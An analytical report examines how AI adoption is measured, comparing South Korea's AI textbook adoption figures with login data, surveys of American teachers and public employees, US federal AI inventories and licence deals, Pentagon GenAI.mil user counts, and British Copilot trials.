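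Adoption fell less than the publisher had predicted, from 37% of schools in the first semester to 19%, or 2,095 schools, in the second, according to figures compiled by Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who had opposed the programme. The textbooks lost their official status and schools lost the subsidy at the same time, under a government that disliked the policy, so the fall doesn't show how much each of these mattered. Publishers have since cut staff. The education company Visang spent 37.3% less on research in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026).

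### Counting schools

To adopt an AI textbook, a school needed approval from its operation committee, which reviews textbook choices, and then from its principal. Two weeks before the term began, many schools had announced a choice that their committees had not approved. The Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide* gives the counts of announced choices and approved choices for 14 February, and the same newspaper's *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%* gives the ministry's count three days later.

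| What counted as adoption | Date (2025) | All schools | Schools in Daegu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee had approved the choice | 14 February | 17.2% | 52.1% |
| Approved or planned | 14 February | 33.6% | 98.3% |
| Selected or planned, ministry data | 17 February | 32.4% | 100% |

The education minister told parliament that the adoption rate was about 30%, but that figure included planned adoptions. In Daegu, a large conservative city, figures reported within a single week put adoption at half, nearly all and all of the schools. The lower counts also had faults. They showed no approvals in six of the 17 regions, which may mean that no school there had finished the approval process or that nobody had collected the data. Jeju's share, including plans, was 68% in the first set of figures and 41% in the second.

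Most of the planned adoptions seem to have happened. The rate was 33% at the end of February, and Kang, who had no reason to make the programme look good, put it at 37% for the whole semester. The ministry had stretched the definition of adoption for a few weeks, but its number was a fair forecast of how many schools would sign up.

The 33% figure is the share of schools that chose an AI textbook for at least one subject, and the share was lower for any single class. The Sun Malaysia reported that 29.1% of elementary schools used one for third-grade English and 23.8% of high schools for mathematics.

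### What the logs recorded

Parliament asked for an audit in February 2025, and the Board of Audit and Inspection, the government's auditor, published its findings on 17 December. The board examined access records from schools that had chosen the textbooks, covering March to the end of May and excluding holidays. On average, 8.1% of students used the textbooks on more than ten days and 60% never logged in. Among first-year high school students, the share who never logged in was 72.8% for English, 71.0% for mathematics and 67.9% for computing.

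Ten days is a low threshold. The period had about 60 school days over 13 weeks, so a student who opened a textbook once a week would have reached it even after missing the first two weeks. The 8.1% is therefore roughly the share of students who used the textbooks at least once a week, including any who logged in for only two minutes each time.

If 33% of schools adopted the textbooks and 8.1% of their students used them on more than ten days, an estimated 2.7% of eligible students nationwide were regular users. By the same method, about 13% opened an AI textbook at least once.

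The calculation assumes that adopting schools have as many eligible students, on average, as other schools. If they had 50% more, they would have 42% of the eligible students, and the estimate would rise to 3.4%. Using Kang's 37% instead of 33% would give 3.0%. Using the rates for single subjects would give about 2%, and these rates fit the audit better if its averages are taken by subject. All of these estimates are about a tenth of the official rate or less.

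The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers in adopting schools in late July. Only 14.5% were still using the textbooks, and in high schools 5.4%. The rest had stopped or had never used them. The most common reason for not using them, given by 53%, was that they were digital copies of the paper textbooks with no great benefit. By July the new government's hostility to the textbooks was well known, so some teachers may have been more willing to criticise them than in March. But the survey results are consistent with the access logs, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

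At a parliamentary hearing in October 2025, the lawmaker Baek Seung-ah said that 98.9% of Daegu's schools had adopted the textbooks and 99% of students had accounts. Yet the access rate was 14.2% in the third grade, 12.2% in the first year of middle school and 7% in the first year of high school, according to 진 (2025), in *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’*. Baek concluded that about one student in ten used the textbooks, but the report of the hearing doesn't define the access rate. Nationally, about 40% of students in adopting schools had logged in at least once, so either Daegu's figure measures something narrower, such as use on a typical day, or its students used the textbooks much less than students elsewhere.

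### The dispute over grants

A week before the term began, the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union accused the ministry of using funding to push up adoption. The union said officials had told regional education offices that they would lose special grants, which also pay for devices and digital infrastructure, if adoption was below 15%. The Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?* reported that Lee Jeong-seon, the superintendent of schools in Gwangju, expected the ministry to halve the grant for digital tutors, who help schools use the technology, and to cut the money for each "digital leading school" from 30 million won to 10 million.

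The ministry denied that it was cutting grants uniformly. It said it had drafted the plan for leading schools when the textbooks were still compulsory, had to revise it now that they weren't, and was still collecting the regional offices' opinions. But it said it would consider selection rates when assigning digital tutors, because regions with more adopting schools would need more help. Both sides therefore agreed that some funding would depend on adoption, but disagreed about whether this was a penalty or a sensible way to allocate tutors.

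Which regions fall below a 15% threshold also depends on how adoption is defined. Incheon was reported among the regions below it, although 20% of schools there had selected the textbooks or planned to. If only formal approvals counted, Seoul (6.4%) and Daejeon (7.9%) would have been below it too.

Even if the union's account is right, the threat probably did little to raise the adoption rate. Lee said that the ministry brought up the cuts only after some regions had reported low rates, when most schools had already made their choice. The rate was 32.4% on 20 February and 33% on 28 February, The Korea Herald reported. Even if the threat caused all the later growth to 37%, which is unlikely, it added only about five points. The cuts would also have fallen on regional offices, but schools chose the textbooks, so the threat could work only if the offices pressured schools. Gwangju's office instead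 prepared a joint petition with other regions.

Payments per head have inflated official reports of vaccinations and school enrolment, but Korean schools did sign up for the textbooks. The subsidy for subscription fees was probably a stronger incentive than the disputed grants, because it made the textbooks cheap for schools with no firm plan to use them. Adoption halved after August, which fits this explanation, though the change in the textbooks' legal status could also explain the drop.

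In Daegu the union blamed local officials. The ministry had told schools in a letter of 31 January that the choice was theirs. The Asia Business Daily's *Is AI Textbook 'Autonomous' Selection Justified?* reported the union's claims that Daegu's education office left those words out when it passed the letter on, and that principals pressed for adoption over teachers' objections. The union announced a criminal complaint against the city's superintendent, Kang Eun-hee. She told the October hearing that there had been no coercion and that teacher training had won schools over. Daegu's adoption rate was twice that of the next highest region, Gangwon, which had 49%. A gap that large probably required an unusual effort by the education office, but that effort may have been energetic promotion rather than pressure.

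### Why so few students used them

Politics helps explain which schools adopted the textbooks. *South Korea slows down on AI education*, an article from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that adoption was highest in Daegu, where Yoon had won 75% of the vote, and much lower in more liberal places such as Sejong (8%) and Gwangju (12%). Politics explains use less well, since access rates were not high even in Daegu. Uncertainty may have mattered more than party loyalty, because teachers had little reason to rebuild a year's lessons around a product that the next government might abolish.

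The period was also short, at three months. Schools had to register the textbooks, enter timetables and update student records in a national system, which the ministry expected to delay use by one or two weeks. A high school student on Jeju told Rest of World that technical problems had held up all his classes. These problems could account for some of the students who never logged in, but in Daegu 99% of students had accounts and few used them. Teachers in American schools took a decade or more to use computers regularly, so three months can't show how many would eventually have used AI textbooks. They are a fair test of whether the adoption rate matched classroom use that spring.

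In a December 2024 union survey, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers called the training they had received insufficient. The union was campaigning against the textbooks and its members may not be typical, but the result is so lopsided that inadequate training was probably a real problem.

The evidence for weak content is better, because it comes from teachers in schools that had chosen the textbooks as well as from opponents. Kang Kyung-sook told the minister that printed textbooks take 18 months to develop and nine to review, while the AI textbooks had taken 12 months to develop and three to review. The auditors found that the ministry issued its technical standards in December 2023, more than three months after inviting publishers to submit textbooks, and that publishers then had to redesign their systems. *A Study on the Factors Affecting Elementary School Teachers’ Intention to Use*, Choi and Kim's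 survey of elementary teachers in and around Seoul, found that the expected benefit to their work was the strongest predictor of whether they intended to use the AI textbooks. If that is right, the reason given by half the teachers in the audit's survey was the one most likely to discourage them from using the textbooks.

One elementary teacher near Seoul told Rest of World that the textbooks saved time and helped struggling students. *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (Choi, 2025) reports a survey by the publishers and their trade association in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, compared with under half of those who didn't. The publishers took this as a sign that critics hadn't tried the textbooks. It is at least as likely that teachers who found them useful kept using them and the others stopped.

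The printed textbook was probably also part of the problem. The Korean ministry's original instructions gave every class a paper textbook alongside the AI one, so teachers who saw no advantage in the AI version could use the paper one instead. In England, teachers had to write on the interactive whiteboard because it had often replaced the old board.

High schools had the lowest use of the AI textbooks, but their teachers are the most likely to use other AI. In the 2026 survey of Korean teachers that Financial News reported, 70.5% of high school teachers said they used generative AI in their lessons and assessment, a higher share than in elementary or middle schools. A year earlier, 5.4% of high school teachers in the audit's survey were still using the AI textbooks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because AI tools improved in between, but they make a general dislike of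 AI an even less likely explanation for low textbook use in high schools than in other schools.

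## Surveys of AI use by teachers and public employees

South Korea's auditors could check the adoption rate for AI textbooks because the textbooks recorded every login. No ministry has such a record for a teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT on her own phone, so estimates of that kind of use come almost entirely from surveys. For American teachers and public employees, figures published since 2023 range from about 20% to 94%. Some of that range reflects real growth, but much of it comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked.

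### What principals reported

Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. They asked whether teachers at the school were using generative AI for teaching-related tasks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The share of principals who said yes was 6% for 2022, about 20% for 2023 and 90% for 2025.

A school can count towards the 90% whether a handful of its teachers use AI or all of them do. Suppose a school has 40 teachers, each with the same independent chance p of using AI. The chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰, which reaches 90% when p is 5.6%. Once a fifth of teachers use AI, practically every school has a user and the measure can barely rise further.

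Actual use is well above 5.6%. The same principals estimated that 40% of their teachers used AI for administrative tasks and 37% for planning lessons. Both figures are guesses about colleagues, but each is less than half the headline figure.

The 20% for 2023 looks too low. RAND, an American research organisation, found from its standing panel of teachers that nearly one in five were using AI tools for teaching that autumn (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*). If those teachers had been spread evenly, almost every school would have had some. They could all have worked in a fifth of the schools only if about 90% of the teachers there used AI. Use may have grown over the summer, but it is more likely that many principals didn't know what their teachers were doing, or took the question to mean teachers in general.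 Part of the steep rise to 90% may therefore reflect principals learning about AI use that was already happening.

Principals also had to recall events from up to three and a half years earlier. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so those who reported use by June 2022 either were thinking of older tools or had the date wrong.

Of the roughly 73,000 principals invited, 1.7% answered. Campos and Singleton weighted the answers to match American schools on poverty, income and race, but principals who are interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply. The researchers offered randomly chosen principals a guaranteed payment, which raised the response rate from 1.3% to as much as 1.9%. Differences between types of school stayed about the same whatever the payment. That is reassuring about the differences, but less so about the 90% figure, because over 98% of principals did not reply even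 to the best offers.

Schools' formal measures lagged behind teachers' use of AI. By June 2025, 64% of schools had given staff at least some training on generative AI, and 58% had no written policy on it. Only 24% had a licence for an AI tutoring platform, and 13% had spent federal pandemic relief on AI. Funding can't explain much of the spread of AI among teachers if so few schools spent money on it.

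Campos and Singleton explain the lag with a simple model. A school's payoff from AI is Λ + B − C, where Λ is the value of easy uses such as drafting lesson plans, B is the extra benefit of building AI into teaching, and C is the cost of the training, policies and tools this requires. A school gains from the easy uses whenever Λ is positive, even if B never exceeds C. This fits the survey, in which 88% of principals said AI never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching. But the model assumes that the school decides whether to use AI, and in most schools teachers seem to have started without a school decision.

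Schools can also have written policies without giving teachers guidance. At most 42% of the principals' schools had a written policy, yet only 18% of teachers said in early 2026 that they had received formal guidance on using AI for any of ten tasks, according to Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. Part of the difference is probably because a policy can cover cheating but not lesson planning.

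### Teachers' own answers

Several organisations have surveyed American teachers about AI use. RAND's later results appear in the California School Boards Association's *Survey highlights how teachers and principals are using AI* and Colleges4Us' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* Gallup surveyed teachers in spring 2025, and *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) gives its newest figure. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026) describes the surveys Education Week's research centre has run since 2023.

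Other surveys reached less typical groups. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports on a poll by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) describes a single school district.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and Singleton | 1,254 principals | Teachers at the school used generative AI | By June 2025 | 90% of schools |
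| RAND, in Kaufman and colleagues | Public school teachers | Using AI tools for teaching | Autumn 2023 | Nearly 20% |
| RAND, in CSBA | English, mathematics and science teachers | AI for planning or teaching | 2023–24 | 25% |
| RAND, in Colleges4Us | Core-subject teachers | Use of AI | 2025 | 53% |
| Gallup | 2,232 public school teachers | AI for any of nine work tasks | Spring 2025 | 60%, of whom about half weekly |
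| Gallup, in Brenan | School educators | Used AI tools last year | Published October 2026 | 59% |
| Education Week, in Langreo | Teachers | "A little", "some" or "a lot" | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 34%, 32%, 61% |
| TPT, in THE Journal | 11,500 educators worldwide | Includes people who tried it once or twice | 2026 report | 80% |
| American Institutes for Research | Educators in one district | Use "in some capacity" | 2026 | 94%, with 56% regular |

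Gallup recruited its teachers from RAND's panel, so recruitment probably explains little of the difference between Gallup's 60% and RAND's 53% in 2025. Gallup surveyed teachers of all subjects and prompted them with a list of nine tasks, which helps people remember things they would otherwise forget. Education Week's 34% for 2023 is nearly double RAND's figure for that autumn, and Education Week explicitly invited teachers who used AI "a little" to say yes. Kaufman and colleagues noted at the time that another survey had suggested higher use than theirs, and that measurement problems made it hard to know which was right.

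Combining figures from different surveys can exaggerate growth. Fournier and Łodzikowski (2026), in *Addressing the Reality Gap*, wrote that use by American teachers had "jumped" from 18% in autumn 2023 to 60% in the 2024–25 school year, but the first figure is RAND's and the second is Gallup's. RAND's own figures for core subjects rose from 25% to 53% over roughly the same time, which is still very fast, but an increase of 28 points instead of 42.

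The threshold for counting someone as an AI user makes a bigger difference than any of this. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 32% of teachers used AI at least weekly. In TPT's poll, 80% of respondents counted as users, but that included the 22% of respondents who had tried AI only once or twice. TPT's respondents came from a marketplace for teaching materials and may well be keener on AI than other teachers. A loose threshold can also exaggerate differences between places. The Arkansas edition of Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 71% of the state's teachers used AI, 11 points above the national figure, but their lead in weekly use was only four points (36% to 32%).

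The share of teachers who use AI at all seems to have stopped growing for now. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November that Education Week's researchers had found educators' use steady over the past year. Gallup's figure barely moved between its two surveys. Teachers who already use AI may still be using it more often, since neither figure changes when a teacher goes from monthly to daily use. Gallup's surveys of all American employees did show more frequent use between February and August 2026.

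### Public employees

The main evidence that actual use can exceed formal adoption is still the ten-country survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, in which 65% of EU respondents had used generative AI at work and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The gap was narrower in Britain (55% and 36%), and it also appeared in the United States (70% and 32%) and South Africa (84% and just over 50%). British use was 22% in the researchers' 2023 survey.

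The rise in Britain is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the 2025 figure seems to include people who had stopped using generative AI. Across all kinds of AI, 74% of respondents had used it at work and 63% still did. If British users of generative AI stopped at the same rate, about 47% were current users, which is still more than double the 2023 figure.

In South Africa, half of generative AI users used it daily and another 39% weekly. In the other regions, 20% to 35% used it daily and about 40% weekly. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read or edit documents. Working directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. This suggests that staff had sped up their paperwork but changed little of what a nurse or social worker does for people. About 80% of users said AI made them more productive.

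Esnaashari and colleagues did not weight the answers from Prolific to match the public workforce. The questionnaire was in English everywhere, including Poland and Italy. The EU sample had only 568 people from seven countries; 41% were under 30 and 41% worked in education. In that sample, 86% of people in education had used some form of AI, compared with 74% overall. If education's share of the sample were 20%, the overall figure would drop only to about 70%.

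That calculation can't correct for people on Prolific being more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. Other surveys of American public employees give a rough idea of how much this matters. New Jersey's state government surveyed its own staff in the *NJ State Worker Survey*, and a Hoover Institution survey covered more than a thousand civil servants in twelve states. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives results from InnovateUS, a non-profit that trains public employees and asks about their experience before they start a course.

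| Survey of American public employees | Who answered | Period | Had used AI at work | Used it often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of New Jersey | State staff | 2024 | 21% | – |
| Hoover Institution | Over 1,000 civil servants in 12 states | 2024 | 25% | About 17% weekly |
| InnovateUS, in Blake | 106,300 answers from trainees | June 2024–May 2026 | About 35% | – |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | 950 people on Prolific | March 2025 | 70% | At least 45% weekly, by the lowest regional rate |
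| Gallup | Public employees | Late 2025 | 43% (at least a few times a year) | 21% several times a week |

InnovateUS found that 51% of trainees had never used generative AI and another 14% had used it only privately, so about 35% had used it at work. McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use*, reports the same result as nearly two-thirds having no workplace experience. The sample is very large but may not be representative, because training is voluntary and people often take an introductory course because they haven't used the technology. The answers were also collected over two years in which use was growing, so the 51% doesn't apply to any single date and is probably too high for 2026. Among New York State staff trained on the same platform, 41% were new to generative AI, according to Government Technology.

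Gallup's 43% falls between the figure for trainees, who are likely to understate their use, and the figure for people on Prolific, who are likely to overstate it. It is well below the Prolific figure even though Gallup asked about nine months later. Part of that difference comes from wording, since Gallup's threshold excludes people who tried AI once and stopped.

If the Prolific samples overstated use in Europe by the same proportion, the EU's 65% would fall to about 40% and Britain's 55% to about 34%. The EU figure would still be twice the share who said their organisation had adopted AI, but the British gap would disappear, since 36% reported organisational adoption. This adjustment is crude, and employees may not know what their employer has bought. Still, it suggests that the evidence that use exceeds organisational adoption is good for the EU and much weaker for Britain.

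The surveys agree more closely on the share of users who use AI frequently. About two-thirds of the civil servants who used AI in the Hoover survey did so weekly. In Esnaashari and colleagues' survey, at least 65% of users in every region did so, and 89% did in South Africa. In Gallup's 2025 survey, just over half of the teachers who used AI did so weekly. When a survey reports only that people "use" AI, it is roughly right to assume that about half of them or more use it every week.

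### Staff who hide their use

In New Jersey, 39% of staff said they used generative AI at home and 21% at work. Their employer was asking, so some home users may have thought it safer not to report using it at work. Staff elsewhere also have reason to be careful. Among InnovateUS trainees who didn't use AI, 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to.

Where employers supply an AI tool, hidden use may add fewer users than it first seems. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of 130 Scottish public sector staff by the magazine Futurescot. Three-quarters used AI tools their organisation had approved, nearly always Microsoft Copilot, and 52% did so at least weekly. Across the whole sample, 21%, or about 27 people, admitted to using unapproved tools for work. Among weekly users, that share was 26%, or about 18 people. So roughly two-thirds of those who used unapproved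 tools were already regular users of AI.

For these people, hidden use raises the intensity of use more than the number of users. One local authority manager used ChatGPT or Claude for research and wording because they worked better than the approved tool. Almost one in five of those who called their organisation's rules clear still used unapproved tools. The sample is small and not representative, and the finding can't be extended to places like most of the EU, where few respondents said their organisation had adopted AI and hidden use probably adds new users.

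In the Scottish survey, 20 of the 130 respondents had an approved tool but chose not to use it, so counting licences would wrongly include them as users. They rated their trust in AI at 1.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.5 for the whole sample.

### Staff who overstate it

People may also claim to use AI because they think they should. Esnaashari and colleagues' survey accidentally tested this by asking respondents which of several official AI guidelines they had heard of. Among the Americans, 9% said they knew the British government's framework for generative AI, compared with 8% of British respondents. Few American public employees have any reason to know that document, so most of that 9% were probably guessing, confusing it with something else or trying to look informed.

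If 9% of people who had never used generative AI likewise said they had, the EU's true figure would be (65 − 9) ÷ (100 − 9), or about 62%. Such exaggeration would change the result much less than recruiting on Prolific probably does. It could matter more where managers expect staff to use AI. Over half of South African users said AI had raised what others expected of them, compared with fewer than 20% elsewhere, and reported use was also highest in South Africa.

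Stated reasons for not using AI also need some caution. Of the non-users in InnovateUS's data, 28% said AI didn't apply to their role and 23% said they didn't know how to use it. When Campos and Singleton asked principals what held their schools back, principals named costs, teachers' skills and misuse by students. Yet schools whose principals named these obstacles had not integrated AI measurably less than others. The principal's view of whether AI had improved learning predicted integration much better, although a school that uses AI more also gives its principal more chances to see benefits.

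Comparing people's answers with usage logs would settle some of this, but Esnaashari and colleagues, Campos and Singleton, and InnovateUS all relied on self-reports. Checks of memory against records in other fields give reason to worry. Ethiopian carers, for example, forgot many of the children's vaccine doses recorded in clinic registers. People should remember using AI at work better, because it is more recent and more frequent than a child's vaccination, but without logs nobody can say how much better.

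A comparison of survey answers with usage records would need to cover the same people and the same tools. If an employee uses ChatGPT on her phone every day and reports daily AI use, she would appear to be exaggerating if researchers checked her answer only against her employer's Copilot records.

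## Licences, usage records and trials of AI assistants in government

An employer could check what its staff tell pollsters about AI against its licence records and any logs of who opens the tools. American federal agencies publish a good deal about their AI, but mostly lists of projects and counts of people with access. British departments have gone further and tested an assistant on their own staff.

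### What an entry in the American inventories means

Under an executive order of December 2020, which Congress later turned into law, American federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a "use case" as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Agencies must list uses that are in development, being piloted, deployed, or retired since the previous inventory, and should "err on the side of inclusion" if unsure. A use counts as deployed if the agency is actively authorising or using it, so a tool that staff are allowed to use but don't could qualify.

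The inventory form has fields for the vendor, the expected benefits and the starting date, but not the number of users. Agencies may also report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, once for the whole organisation on a separate list. A chatbot that thousands of people use daily may therefore take up one line on that list, while a prototype seen only inside a laboratory gets its own entry. This makes some sense, because the inventories are meant to provide transparency and help control risky systems, but it makes them a poor measure of adoption.

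### How the totals grew

| Inventory | Entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | About 1,200 | GAO |
| 2023 | About 700 | FedScoop |
| 2024 | 2,133 | FedScoop |
| 2025 | 3,611 | Global Government Forum |

The first figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The next two come from FedScoop, a news site about government technology. The 2022 and 2023 totals were compiled separately, so the fall between them probably doesn't mean that agencies gave up AI.

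The reported growth in US federal AI use cases in 2025 depends on which 2024 total is used as the baseline. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported a 105% rise from 1,757 entries. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported a 70% rise from 2,133, a later and more complete count for 2024.

Even the lower rate overstates the growth in use. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, after it started to include research projects that it had previously left out. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. Without NASA, the total grew by 51%.

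The remaining growth is probably a mixture of new uses and better reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the 2025 entries with a known stage were pilots or at an earlier stage, and FedScoop put retired uses at about 9%. That leaves roughly a third in full operation, or somewhat over 1,000 uses, compared with about 200 reported in 2022. The two years cover different sets of agencies, but the number of working systems seems to have grown faster than the total, so better reporting alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

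GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Of the 282, 57% were still approved ideas or were being bought or developed.

### What auditors found wrong with the lists

In its 2023 review, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 AI inventories. Two included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, MeriTalk reported. It then listed seven uses for 2025, and its officials said none was close to full implementation.

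GAO looked most closely at the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. But 42 of the 126 had begun before June 2022, so the number of projects under way at most tripled while the inventory grew more than twelvefold. The IRS classed 77 of the 126 as in development.

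The auditors found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the entries didn't mention any expected benefit. One entry covered three separate uses of the same system for choosing tax returns to audit. The IRS also left out some tools, including AI that a contractor used to verify taxpayers' identities and tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. Some officials didn't know that the rules covered software from contractors. After the staff cuts of 2025, the IRS suspended its quality checks and accepted partial entries.

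These mistakes run in both directions, unlike the errors in the vaccination figures that governments sent to Gavi. This may be partly because agencies aren't paid for each entry. But they do face political pressure to show progress on AI, and a rule that favours inclusion lets them respond to it without lying.

### Licences for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, agreed with OpenAI that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Days later Anthropic offered its Claude assistant to all three branches of government for the same price (GSA, 2025). Other companies followed. GSA's *Buy SI* price list, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI and was updated in November 2026, lists Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency, xAI's Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25.

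American schools had to pay part of the bill for internet wiring under the E-Rate, so a purchase was some evidence that they wanted it. A federal agency's 47-cent purchase is almost no evidence of demand. The official totals nonetheless count access. In September 2026 GSA said that the agreements had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 per employee. GSA's announcement doesn't explain how the savings were calculated, but if they are measured against normal prices, they include licences that no agency would have bought at those prices. An OMB official told a FedScoop event that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, which is also a count of access.

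FedScoop described a debate among government technology specialists over whether the low prices were temporary. Two companies have now ended them. OpenAI's new agreement, due to start in October 2026, charges agencies by the token (a small piece of text that the model reads or writes) at half the usual rate. Anthropic now gives a 40% discount on tokens.

This change should improve the evidence. Under the OpenAI deal an agency pays no platform fee and has no minimum order, so it has a strong reason to track whose use adds to the bill and no reason to count licences. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports. If agencies published those reports, outsiders could see how much each agency used AI, though not whether it was worth the money.

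### The Pentagon's six user counts

The Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, has published more about the use of a single AI service than any of the civilian agencies above. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil to give soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Gemini. Two months later it published a user count in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and OpenAI gave its own figure in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Officials have since given other figures, which appear in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026), Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) and a Department of War notice.

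| Month (2026) | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February | Department of War | Over 1 million people have used it |
| February | OpenAI | "Used by 3 million" personnel |
| June | Chief technology officer, in DefenseScoop | 1.5 million of 3.5 million people use AI "every day" |
| June | Department of War | Over 1.6 million have used it |
| September | Deputy undersecretary, in Harper | 1.7 million of 3 million have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day |
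| September | Senior official, in Graham | More than 2 million users in one week |

OpenAI's figure, the only one from a seller, counts eligible people. The department's own count that month was about a third as high. In June, the chief technology officer counted everyone who had ever used the service as a daily user. Three months later, a colleague put near-daily users at a third of that number. The last two figures were reported within about a day of each other, but one gives more users for a single week than the other gives for all time. They can't both count individual people unless one is badly out of date. One may count something else, such as sessions.

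The department also said in June that staff had generated "tens of millions of prompts" (questions or instructions) in the first six months. That is at most 99 million, or about 60 for each of the 1.6 million users, which is two or three a week. Many people joined partway through, so a typical user's rate was probably higher once they had started. Still, the claim that 1.5 million people all used it daily is very hard to believe, because a single prompt from each of them every working day would have produced over 30 million in one month, and regular users send far more than one a day.

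The September estimate of 500,000 daily users is more plausible. That is 17% of the department's 3 million people, close to the 16% of all American employees who told Gallup in August 2026 that they used AI daily. The official said only that these people "seem to be" using AI pretty much every day. Measured by daily use, adoption at the Pentagon is about 17%, while 57% have tried the service and 100% have access to it.

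Part of the rapid uptake was probably people moving their existing AI use to an official system. The chief technology officer said that people already used AI in their private lives and knew what it could do, but it "just wasn't available at work".

### Two British trials of the same assistant

In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service ran a trial that gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. Its June 2025 report put the average time saving at 26 minutes a day per user, based on users' own estimates in a survey. The government publicised this as nearly two weeks a year.

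The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot over the same months with 1,000 licences. Most of the users were volunteers, and the department chose the others at random. About 300 agreed to let evaluators analyse their data. The evaluators collected users' opinions and diaries of the time they saved, but also examined usage data and watched people with and without Copilot do set tasks.

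Copilot looked less useful in the observed tasks than in the diaries. People with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than people without it, though they saved very little time on emails. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis.

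About two-thirds of users in the department's pilot used Copilot at least weekly, and about 30% used it daily. They averaged 72 actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If staff in the wider trial used it about as often, each action would have had to save 23 minutes to produce the average saving of 26 minutes a day. One request might save that much time on a report, but probably not on an email.

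The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Newspapers could therefore report within three months of each other that Copilot saved civil servants two weeks a year and that it had no measurable benefit. The two evaluations conflict less than those reports suggest, because the larger trial measured how much time people felt they had saved, while the department looked for signs that they got more or better work done. The department's evaluation was not designed mainly to measure productivity and collected little data on it, so its finding is weak evidence that there was no gain.

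I trust the observed tasks more than either set of estimates, because users have to imagine how long a task would have taken without the tool, and may include tasks they would otherwise have skipped. But the observations covered only a handful of tasks, and the people watched may have had little practice. Both trials tested the Copilot of 2024. AI models have improved a great deal since then, particularly at data analysis, so the poor Excel results are weak evidence about the tools of 2026. Self-reported savings have the same problem whichever model people use.

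### Free tools and a taught method in Brazil

In Britain, the assistants arrived in software that staff already used. In Brazil's Federal District, officials could open a free chatbot in a browser but, by one manager's account, didn't use it for work until they were taught how. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes two offices where he introduced a 20-hour course on how the models work, how to write instructions for them, which tasks suit them, and the law on confidential data. Staff also used chatbots that his teams had loaded with the relevant laws, removing names and case numbers before asking anything. A person checked every draft.

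| Office | Measure | Year before | First year with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department, internal discipline | Average processing time | 17.9 days (2023) | 14.7 days (2024) |
| | Cases processed | 1,752 | 1,581 |
| Economic development department, internal control | Average processing time | 34 days (2024) | 17 days (2025) |
| | Cases processed | 256 | 336 |
| | Technical reports | 66 | 122 |

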